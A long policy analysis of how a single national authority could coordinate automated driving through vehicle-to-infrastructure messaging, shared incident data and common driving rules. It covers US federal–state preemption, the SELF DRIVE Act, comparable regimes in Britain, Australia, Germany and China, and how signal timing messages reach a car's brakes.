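# A single national road authority for automated driving: communication, shared incident data and common driving rules

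## Automated driving and the three tasks of a national authority

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can do all the driving for a sustained period, with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. Vehicles with such systems carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and in China and the Gulf. Each company writes its own software and learns mostly from its own mistakes. To change this, a single national road authority would have powers over automated vehicles, roadside communication standards and incident data. It would have three tasks: make vehicles and roads exchange messages, collect and share incident data, and set common rules for driving behaviour.

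The single authority examined here is a hypothetical design. In the United States, the relevant powers are split between the federal government, the states and the cities, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, DC.

### What the vehicles can do, and where

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels.

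| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises | Lane centring |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Traffic-jam chauffeur |
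| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | None in service |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving, even with both hands off the wheel, and the technology is called driver assistance. From Level 3, the system is driving and is called an ADS. Some publications use these terms more loosely. Buckley and colleagues use "ADS" for systems that do only part of the driving, and *The International Connected and Automated Mobility Landscape 2026* (McKinney, Naik and Perslow, 2026), an 11-country overview for the British organisation Zenzic, labels Level 2 "occasional self-driving". SAE does not use that label, and a Level 2 driver who believes it may stop watching the road. It also makes a count of "self-driving" crashes hard to interpret unless readers know which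 levels are included.

Most commercial services today run at Level 4. The "limited conditions" in the table are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other circumstances in which its designers intend it to work. One robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of a single city in any weather except heavy snow. The company sets these limits first, but a regulator can narrow them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo vehicles had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that the department cited a pattern of such incursions.

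The order applied only in California, but Waymo then chose to stop driverless freeway trips everywhere else too. Before the pause, it offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second such pause of the year. A similar run of incidents in May had led to a nationwide pause and corrections, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

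When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, or something in it breaks, it has to hand control to a person or reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A car stopped at the kerb with its hazard lights on meets this definition, but arguably so does one that has halted in the middle of a junction. The two may be about equally safe for the passenger, but stopping in the junction is much worse for the traffic behind.

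A vehicle with no one in the driver's seat can often get help from remote staff. Waymo's California vehicles stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per thousand miles, according to the analysis of state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### How many there are

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. It provides more than half a million rides a week, by the company's count in Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. In all of 2025 it gave 15 million, which works out at under 300,000 a week. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, puts it in 15 US cities with 15 more next in line. (The gap between 15 cities and 13 operating areas is presumably a matter of how one counts neighbouring cities.)

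The size of the fleet is less certain, because Waymo is guarded about it. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates from around the start of September, which include over 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and a few dozen in Denver. The ten largest entries add up to about 3,600, which is roughly consistent with Semafor's figure of 4,000.

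Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. 新浪汽车's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026) reported that Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October. Waymo claims, based on its own comparison, that over the miles to June its vehicles had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even if that claim is correct, the freeway ban can also be justified, because the Burlingame incursion involved no collision or injury and so would not be counted in a crash rate.

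Ride counts also understate how much traffic a fleet adds, because they leave out the miles cars drive empty. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's 33.3 million miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may be preparing for new territory, or that operations may have been inefficient after the freeway pause, but says it is impossible to tell which from the data.

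Tesla is well behind Waymo, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles with a human supervisor. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, runs in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on 10 December. The Texas vehicle register held 1,107 Cybercabs in late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Some registered cars may not be in service, and riders may have missed some that are, so the number in service could be anywhere between those two figures. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo drives about seven times as far as Tesla nationally each week,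 even though Tesla had just beaten it in Austin for one week.

The Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October, according to company results summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Some of those are test sites. Apollo Go runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet during the third quarter, but it is still testing in London and on Hong Kong's airport island. Its vehicles covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) that quarter and more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in total by the end of October. If Waymo and Apollo Go define an autonomous mile in the same way, which is not clear, Waymo drove further in California alone that quarter than Apollo Go did worldwide. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told a business summit in November that robotaxis in service have a safety record about ten times that of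 human drivers. *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026) reports the claim but gives no method for it.

Figures for driverless trucks are much harder to find. Buckley and colleagues report automated freight operations in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. McKinney and colleagues see investment moving from passenger services to freight between logistics hubs, and note that France has extended its legal framework to automated heavy goods vehicles. Trucks matter to a national authority out of proportion to their number because long-distance freight crosses state lines, while robotaxis mostly stay within one state.

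### One intersection

Suppose the traffic signal at a busy four-way junction goes dark at twenty to six on a winter evening. A robotaxi from company A is approaching from the south and one from company B from the west, among human drivers. Two blocks east, behind a tall building, an ambulance has its siren on.

Each robotaxi can handle much of this situation on its own. Its cameras can detect that the signal is unlit. Its software can treat the junction as an all-way stop, as many US states require of human drivers, and track the other cars well enough to take its turn. Once its cameras, or its microphones if it has them, detect the ambulance, the robotaxi can slow down and give way. If the software finds no acceptable move, it can request help from remote staff or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. On many evenings, this would be enough without any help from an authority.

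One evening, car A might stop at the line and wait for a gap while car B edges into the junction, detects the ambulance late and stops there until its remote staff answer. Both companies could defend what their car did, but the ambulance cannot get through.

**Messages between road and vehicle** would give the cars more time to react. Direct messaging between a vehicle and anything around it is called V2X, and the part that links vehicles to road equipment is called V2I. With V2I, both cars could learn of the dead signal while still several blocks away and take another street. With V2X, the ambulance could transmit its position and direction while the building still hid it from every camera. However, a signal without power can't transmit unless it has a battery, so the warning might have to come from the city's traffic centre over the mobile network. Car B could also receive the ambulance's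 position perfectly and still stop in the wrong place, because the message wouldn't determine how the car responds. McKinney and colleagues already call V2X connectivity a "foundational safety layer" across the world, which is hard to reconcile with how much of this evening's events the cars can handle with their own sensors.

**Shared incident data** would help at the next dark signal, though not with this ambulance. Suppose a car from company A had blocked a fire engine in another city a month earlier. A's engineers would have the sensor logs and perhaps a fix, while company B's engineers would have heard nothing or seen a few seconds of phone video. A national authority could require A to report the event, work out what went wrong and pass the lesson to B, which could then run the same scene in simulation before meeting it on the street. This would depend on how "incident" is defined.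 If companies had to report only crashes, A would not have to report the blocked fire engine, because there was no collision.

**Common driving behaviour** would determine what both cars do once they have the facts. A rule might require an automated vehicle at an unlit traffic signal to stop, proceed in order of arrival, and never halt inside the junction when an emergency vehicle is approaching. The ambulance driver could then expect the same behaviour from every driverless car, whatever its make. Human drivers settle these situations with a wave or a flash of the headlights, but a car with nobody in the front seat has fewer ways to communicate. The rule would not help a vehicle that fails to detect the unlit signal or the siren.

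A government could take up any one of these tasks alone, but each would be weaker without the others. Without a common rule, each company's vehicles would respond to a warning about the ambulance in their own way. If the rule itself were causing trouble, nobody would find out without incident data.

### The general case for and against

Supporters of central coordination first argue that it would reduce waste. If every company has to discover the dark-signal problem for itself, the public faces the same mistake several times, and fleets that grow fivefold in a little over a year will repeat it faster. Supporters also argue that coordination would make the vehicles more predictable, because fire crews, police officers and other drivers could learn one set of habits instead of one per company. Their most familiar argument is that rules differ too much between states. The patchwork of state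 requirements on testing, permits, remote driving and licensing is a persistent complaint in the literature that Buckley and colleagues review. In one of the works reviewed, Loftus-Otway and Gallun call for a federal baseline law with uniform state statutes beneath it. Germany offers a partial model, since its Federal Motor Transport Authority now issues Level 4 testing permits that are valid nationwide, whereas earlier exemptions covered only particular areas.

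Opponents' first objection is that a national authority would be too slow. Companies revise their software constantly, while a national standard can take years to agree and more years to amend. Even describing the field takes time. Buckley and colleagues did much of their research by December 2024, published in April 2026, and warned that parts might already be out of date. Opponents also argue that centralisation would make mistakes more widespread. A mistaken national rule, or a false message that every vehicle has to obey, would reach all the fleets at once, whereas a bad software decision at one company today leaves other companies' cars moving. A national office would also be further from local conditions. A city's own staff know which junction floods and which road the ambulances prefer, and a state regulator acted over three cars in a construction closure near Burlingame. Under a single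 authority, a state that wanted to move first or test a different rule might have to ask permission.

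## Who holds the legal powers, and what it takes to unite them

American states decide who may run a driverless service on their roads, which is why California could take Waymo off its freeways in November. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, looks for defects and has companies recall vehicles or update their software. A single authority would need the power to permit and penalize operators, approve vehicles, write traffic law, equip roads, allocate radio spectrum and investigate what goes wrong.

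### Seven powers in five systems

The British column below shows the position once the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force.

| Power | United States | Great Britain | Australia | Germany and the EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Makers self-certify to NHTSA standards | Transport Secretary | Federal infrastructure department | Federal Motor Transport Authority, under EU rules | Industry ministry |
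| Operating permits | States | Transport Secretary, with local consent for taxi-like services | States, for trials; national regulator planned | Federal or regional authority approves the operating area | Cities, within national pilots |
| Traffic law | States | Parliament and devolved governments; councils make local orders | States, from shared model rules | Federal code, which the regions enforce | National law and city rules |
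| Road equipment | States and cities, under a federal manual | National Highways, devolved governments, councils | States and councils | Federal motorway company, regions, municipalities | Local governments |
| Radio spectrum | Federal Communications Commission | Ofcom | Communications and Media Authority | EU harmonises bands; Federal Network Agency assigns them | Industry ministry |
| Investigation | NHTSA for defects; National Transportation Safety Board; police | Statutory inspectors; police | Police; national regulator planned | Police; Federal Motor Transport Authority for defects | Traffic police; market regulator for defects |
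| Sanctions | NHTSA recalls and fines; states suspend permits | Transport Secretary | States; national regulator planned | Federal Motor Transport Authority and regions; EU can fine makers | Police, ministries and cities |

No country gives all seven powers to one body. Road equipment is the hardest to centralise, because cities and regions own most traffic signals and would expect funding to change them. Spectrum usually belongs to a communications regulator that has to balance demand from cars against demand from Wi-Fi and mobile phones.

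China's central government has plenty of power over automated vehicles, but no single office exercises it. The industry ministry, unusually, controls both vehicle approval and radio spectrum. It still shares responsibility for automated driving with the ministries for policing, transport and housing, and the four had to issue a joint notice in November 2023 to open a national pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Cities have filled gaps with their own rules, including Shenzhen in 2022 and Beijing in 2025.

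Germany has national traffic rules and national vehicle approval, which puts it well ahead of the United States. Under its 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, a second authority approves the area where it will run, and a local office registers the vehicle. The European Union sets the technical requirements for type approval, the system in which a regulator approves a model before sale. An approval from one member state counts in the others, but a company's right to run a driverless taxi service there depends on national law.

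### Britain and Australia

Britain will come closest to a single authority. The 2024 Act puts vehicle approval, operator licences, investigation and sanctions under one minister, the Secretary of State for Transport. It also creates two legal roles for companies. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as it is in use. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle could take over, including remote assistance and breakdowns. One company may fill both roles.

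If a vehicle drives badly, the minister can fine the company, suspend the authorisation, or order the company to correct the problem or make amends. The minister appoints inspectors, who investigate incidents to learn from them and do not assign blame. The minister can also require local traffic authorities to supply their traffic orders, such as speed limits and road closures, as digital data.

A council could refuse a robotaxi service even if the minister had approved the car. A company that wants to carry passengers can apply for a permit that exempts it from taxi, private hire and bus law. If its service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority has to consent, which in London is Transport for London.

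Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government scheduled the full regime for the second half of 2027. The gap is long mostly because the Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the government brought passenger permits forward so that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could begin from spring 2026.

Australia has agreed on a design but has yet to put it into operation. At present the federal infrastructure department approves vehicle types, while each state registers vehicles, licenses drivers and permits trials. In 2022 transport ministers backed a single federal Automated Vehicle Safety Law proposed by the National Transport Commission, which advises Australian governments. A national regulator would oversee automated driving systems once they were on the road. A company would have to certify each system's safety and keep it safe afterwards,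 and the regulator could restrict or suspend a system that fell short.

The states would keep their traffic rules but amend them so that this company, rather than a passenger, was responsible for the vehicle's offences. Ministers first aimed to have the law working in 2026, but the target later moved to 2027. Australia's regulator would have a narrower role than Britain's minister, because federal officials would still approve vehicles before sale and the states would still run the roads.

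### How the United States divides the work

Since the 1960s, US federal law has regulated vehicles and state law has regulated drivers. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA checks afterwards. A sister agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, oversees interstate trucks and buses. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash independently and recommend changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

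Preemption, the rule by which national law displaces state law on the same matter, already applies to vehicle standards. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so preemption displaces very little state law in this field, and the states have begun regulating it.

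California and Washington, DC, have taken quite different approaches to automated driving. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and, for paid passenger services, from its Public Utilities Commission. In April 2026 it revised its permit rules to create a way to permit driverless trucks and to change its requirements on data and emergency response. Washington, DC, still requires a driver in the vehicle, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. A bill before its council would create commercial permits, cap the number of vehicles and tax the miles they drive.

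Federal and state roles are increasingly hard to tell apart. Regulating the vehicle and the driver separately made sense when the driver was a person, but an automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also drives it. If it runs a red light, a state treats this as a traffic offence, while NHTSA may treat it as evidence of a defect. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) notes that the Transportation Department makes this point in its recent strategy and describes the federal and state roles as "increasingly complementary".

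### The SELF DRIVE Act

The main attempt to redraw this boundary for passenger vehicles is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), sponsored by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. Two earlier bills of the same name, from 2017 and 2021, did not become law, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

The bill's central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an automated driving system is safe enough for its stated use. A manufacturer would need one before selling the system or putting it into interstate commerce. The bill would also preempt state and local law, so no state or city could prohibit, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of a system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. Nor could they require manufacturers to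 report a "covered crash", because those reports would go to a new national repository.

Both bars appeared in the discussion draft of 5 January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The version Latta introduced on 5 February, available in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), kept them but changed much of the surrounding text.

| Subject | Draft, 5 January | Introduced, 5 February |
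|---|---|---|
| Powers that states expressly keep | No list | Traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection, environmental law; also rules on sales and repair |
| Deadline for crash reports | 20 days after the crash or 7 after notice, whichever is later | 30 days or 10, whichever is later |
| Crash that led only to a police report | Covered | Not covered |
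| Report whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain | Required | Not on the list |
| System counts as the legal driver | In brackets, as an option | Gone |
| Safety management system in the safety case | Optional | Not mentioned |

The list of preserved powers is the largest concession to the states, but it leaves out operating permits, the power California uses most. The first bar doesn't mention permits either. It concerns making, selling and importing vehicles, while Waymo's business is selling rides. A court might decide that a company putting its own fleet on the street is introducing it into interstate commerce, in which case refusing a permit could be an illegal prohibition. The Eno Center reads the clause broadly, as preempting state and local rules that prohibit deployment.

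Two current examples show why that reading matters. California's freeway order is arguably traffic law, since it governs where a vehicle may drive and doesn't restrict its sale. But it is also a prohibition "in part". A cap on fleet size, like the one proposed in Washington, DC, might be upheld as congestion management or struck down as a partial ban. The bill gives no test for distinguishing traffic rules from partial bans, so companies and states would probably spend some years litigating the question.

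The bar on states demanding crash reports is clearer, but it applies only to covered crashes. These must involve a death, an injury needing transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a towed vehicle. A state could still demand reports of other incidents, such as a blocked fire engine or a vehicle driving into a construction closure. Removing police-report crashes from the definition means that fewer crashes would reach the national repository, but states would be free to ask about the ones left out.

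On 10 February the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade voted 12 to 11 to forward the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), still listed that vote as the latest action in early June. The bill set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the rule creating the repository, but the bill had not become law by then.

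### The surface transportation bill and the December deadline

A bill that stalls on its own can still become law as part of a larger one, and there were two candidates. One was the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which went before the same subcommittee on the same day. A staff memorandum, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), lists changes to NHTSA's exemption process and consumer education about vehicle automation among the bill's contents. These subjects are related to automated driving, but the bill included no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

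Their headline refers to the other candidate, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, transit and highway safety. The House transportation committee, not the full House, passed it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. The bill includes a framework for automated trucks and buses but not the SELF DRIVE Act's framework for passenger vehicles. This is largely because the transportation committee handles truck operations, while Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety and had not reached bipartisan agreement on Latta's bill.

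The truck framework would still share some of the ideas. It would use the same engineering definitions and require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The Transportation Department would have two years to write the standard. A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carried hazardous materials or mainly children, and remote drivers would have to be in the United States.

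Accounts of the bill's effect on state law differ. Peters and colleagues describe a clarification that existing federal preemption for truck safety also covers automated trucks. *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes a provision that would stop states from setting safety standards for these vehicles. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because existing law already lets the department strike down a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. Extending that review to automated trucks would open California's rules to challenge but would not abolish them immediately.

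The existing surface transportation law was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress used a stopgap spending bill to extend it to 11 December. The House approved the bill on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, and President Trump signed it the next day, Kimble (2026) reported for a Wisconsin road-building association.

The November elections gave Democrats control of the House from January. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, an appeal from the campaign group Transportation for America, Davis (2026) noted that the full House had never debated the bill and had fewer than 20 working days left. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transportation committee, rejected the appeal and said he would not start from scratch, according to Wilson (2026) in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The truck framework could therefore return in 2027 largely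 intact.

By early December, attention had moved to keeping the government open. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the most likely outcome was another stopgap, which the White House suggested should end on 31 March and some Democrats wanted to end in February. Talks were still going on when Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) wrote *With Nine Days Until Deadline, Jeffries Says Shutdown Can Be Avoided* on 2 December. Another stopgap would fund the government, but any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January would still lapse, and Latta or someone else would have to introduce a fourth SELF DRIVE Act.

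### What the Transportation Department asked for

The department had tried to use the deadline to advance the administration's priorities. On 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote to the leaders of three Senate committees, urging them to include those priorities in any extension, as Roads & Bridges' *What Transportation Priorities Does USDOT Want in an IIJA Extension?* reports. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) quotes the passage on automated vehicles, in which Duffy sought a "voluntary AV pilot program with preemptive authority", higher limits on deployment and federal standards written for driverless vehicles. In return, safety management systems would be mandatory for companies, which would also take part in national data-sharing.

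A safety management system is a company's standing process for finding and controlling its own risks. The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act made it an optional part of the safety case and the introduced bill dropped it, so the department was asking for more regulation than Latta had. The deployment limits come from the exemption process, which lets a company apply to sell a limited number of vehicles that lack something the standards require, such as a steering wheel. On 30 July NHTSA granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

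If preemption applied only to companies that joined the voluntary pilot, those companies would in effect choose a federal regulator over 50 state ones, and the others would stay under state law. This would be a quick way to test central control, but it would also let companies pick whichever regulator they found easier, unless the federal conditions were at least as demanding as those of the stricter states.

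Six weeks later the department published its National Strategy for 2026 to 2030. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026) lists four objectives: to prioritise safety, provide regulatory certainty, promote American innovation and "facilitate interoperable corridors". The strategy covers five agencies within the department but is not binding. Fischer stresses that it does not change the division between federal and state authority. Only Congress could have changed the statute, so leaving that division in place is less of a retreat from the July letter than it might appear.

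The department also declined to ask for one of the seven powers. It expects automated vehicles to work safely on the roads as they are, does not treat V2X as a condition for deployment, and foresees no special investment by road owners. On the interstate corridors, it will convene states to agree on data formats for closures and lane changes. It is also working to make traffic rules machine-readable. Both efforts could help a vehicle crossing a state line if the states choose to take part.

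One item in the strategy could shift power from the states to the federal government without a new law. NHTSA is preparing the first step towards a federal standard for the competence of automated driving systems. If it ever issues a binding standard, the existing preemption rule will apply, and states will lose the right to keep different standards for the same aspects of performance. A separate $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International is meant to inform a single national standard, but its results would preempt state standards only if NHTSA turned them into a regulation.

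### The arguments over preemption

Companies want one set of rules. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association urged the Senate Commerce Committee to use the surface transportation bill to create a comprehensive federal framework, and Honda, in a statement that Fox News carried, praised the SELF DRIVE Act as a route to "a single national standard". The argument is strongest for trucks. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, runs between Fort Worth and Phoenix through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and a truck can't change its software at each border. The argument is weaker for robotaxis, since Waymo has expanded quickly under the current mix of state and local rules. Even so, a state or district that requires a driver in every car keeps driverless taxis out entirely, and a company can't get around that requirement by filing more paperwork.

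States accept part of the industry's case. Their highway officials' association agrees that vehicle design, construction and performance should be a federal responsibility but wants states and local governments to remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. Companies can fairly reply that a state test of driving competence is in effect a vehicle standard. Because a fleet usually shares its software, the strictest large state could set the design for everyone.

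The states' best argument for keeping their permit powers is how quickly they can act. In July NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. The letter called the developers to meetings but, as Fischer describes it, named no company and set no performance standard. California's freeway order, by contrast, was binding on one named company. NHTSA has stronger tools than a letter, including recalls, and a state can overreact. But a national authority that took over state permits would need a way to restrict one company on one kind of road within days.

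Cities argue from experience, and the Eno Center points out that trouble with emergency crews first emerged in the cities where companies deployed early, well before national rules addressed it. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its concerns to Washington after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts. Its mayor, fire chief and police chief backed a House bill to set national requirements for dealing with emergencies. San Francisco perhaps has the most reason of any city to guard its local powers, yet it also wanted federal rules as a minimum it could build on.

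The usual objection to city control is that a robotaxi may cross several municipal boundaries in one ride. At a hearing in July, industry representatives generally supported Washington's permit bill but warned that its vehicle cap and mileage tax could hold the service back. Buckley and colleagues favour integrated federal and state frameworks, along with better preparation by local governments. Their approach is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a city's cap or a federal right to deploy prevails when the two conflict.

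Safety groups object most to removing state powers before federal oversight is in place. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer, safety and insurance groups, insisted that NHTSA's standards project must not replace binding federal rules. This concern applies even more to the SELF DRIVE Act, under which the manufacturer writes the safety case and gives it to NHTSA on request. A state ban would no longer apply once the safety case existed, even if no federal official had read it.

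Supporters can answer that the safety case would be a legal duty enforced by civil penalties, and that NHTSA could specify its contents, demand to see it and still order recalls. People could also still bring common-law claims for injuries. These are real protections, but most of them work after something has gone wrong. The older rule seems better here because state standards are displaced only when a federal standard replaces them. Congress could keep that sequence and still end the differences between state rules, but it would have to wait for NHTSA to finish its work.

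### What Congress can order and what it has to buy

Preemption alone would give a national authority only some of the powers in the table. Congress can override state rules with valid federal law, but it can't force state officials to carry out federal programmes. The Supreme Court applied this anti-commandeering rule in *New York v. United States* (1992), which concerned a law that pushed states to take ownership of radioactive waste, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997), which concerned a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers.

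*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) matters most for the SELF DRIVE Act. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, and explained that valid preemption has to regulate private parties. Latta's clause in the Act would probably pass that test even though it is phrased as an order to states, because in substance it gives manufacturers a right to sell systems that have a safety case. The Court cited airline deregulation as a valid law with similar phrasing, because in substance it gave airlines a right to set their own fares and routes.

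The federal government could not lawfully order California's Department of Motor Vehicles to issue permits on federal criteria, or city police to investigate robotaxi incidents for a national database. Whether it could require cities to install radios on their traffic signals is less clear. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on how states sell drivers' records because the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate their own citizens. The federal government might argue that it can likewise regulate cities as owners of traffic signals, but requiring them to buy and maintain equipment is a much larger demand.

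Germany's constitution has the regions carry out most federal laws, so the federal parliament can write a national traffic code and rely on regional offices to apply it. An American authority would have to build its own field staff or persuade the states to help.

One way to persuade states is to let them choose between running the programme to federal standards and having a federal agency run it in their place. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for surface mining in 1981. It could work for operating permits, with California continuing to issue its own and NHTSA issuing them in states that declined. It would work badly for traffic signals, because NHTSA could not realistically take over every junction in a state that declined.

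The other form is money. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota sued, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld the law. Conditions on federal grants must serve the general welfare, be clear and relate to the purpose of the grant. They must not require anything unconstitutional or amount to compulsion. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

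Congress could attach similar conditions on automated driving to highway grants. To receive its full amount, a state might have to adopt common traffic rules for driverless vehicles, share its incident records and publish road closures in a standard format. Congress would need to set the amount at stake carefully. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found compulsion where states risked losing all their Medicaid funding, which was over 10% of an average state's budget. It did not specify where between those two levels a condition becomes compulsion.

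A state can also refuse the conditions and forgo the money, so conditional funding would produce a uniform system only if nearly every state thought the money was worth the conditions. Like the truck framework and the SELF DRIVE Act, the conditions would have to wait for Congress, which would need to write them into surface transportation law.

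## Vehicle-to-infrastructure communication: how it works and what became of past mandates

The US Transportation Department proposed less than ten years ago to put a V2X radio in every new car, but it now treats V2X as optional for automated vehicles.

### From the traffic signal to the brake

Suppose a car is 130 metres from the stop line at a junction, travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a green light that will turn yellow in two seconds and red in six. At that speed, the car will reach the line in 6.5 seconds, half a second after the light turns red.

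The warning starts in the signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lights. A controller on a fixed timetable can report exactly when the green will end. But many controllers adjust the green to waiting cars and pedestrians, so they can give only an earliest and a latest time. If a pedestrian presses the button or a fire engine requests priority, the forecast can immediately become wrong. Some older controllers can't supply the data without new software.

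The controller passes its data to a roadside unit, a radio usually mounted on the signal pole. About ten times a second, the unit broadcasts a signal phase and timing message, which gives the colour of each light and the time left before it changes. It also sends corrections for satellite positioning and a map message, which describes the lanes and stop lines and identifies which light governs which lane. Errors in the map can easily go unnoticed. If a road crew repaints a through lane as a left-turn lane and nobody edits the file, the unit will keep broadcasting the old layout.

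The radio link reaches a few hundred metres. A building or a lorry can block it, and in dense traffic vehicles' transmissions can interfere with each other. Losing one message hardly matters, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved two metres. Each message carries a digital credential that proves it is genuine, and a car will ignore any message whose credential has expired, even if its content is correct.

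The car's software then has to work out which lane it is in. An American traffic lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so a positioning error of three metres can make the software pick the wrong lane and use the wrong light. Once it has the right lane, it can easily calculate the deceleration needed to stop, which is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. At 20 metres per second with 130 metres to stop, this is 20² / (2 × 130), or about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking.

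A car without the message could start braking 90 metres from the line, when the light turns yellow, and would need to decelerate at about 2.2 m/s². That is still comfortable, so the message helps little when the light is in plain view. If a lorry hid the light until the car was 30 metres away, the car would need to decelerate at 6.7 m/s², which is close to the limit on a wet road or beyond it.

The software warns the driver in a human-driven car and can brake in an automated one. Designers of automated cars must decide what the software should do when the camera detects a green light but the radio reports a red one. Braking for a false red could cause a rear-end collision.

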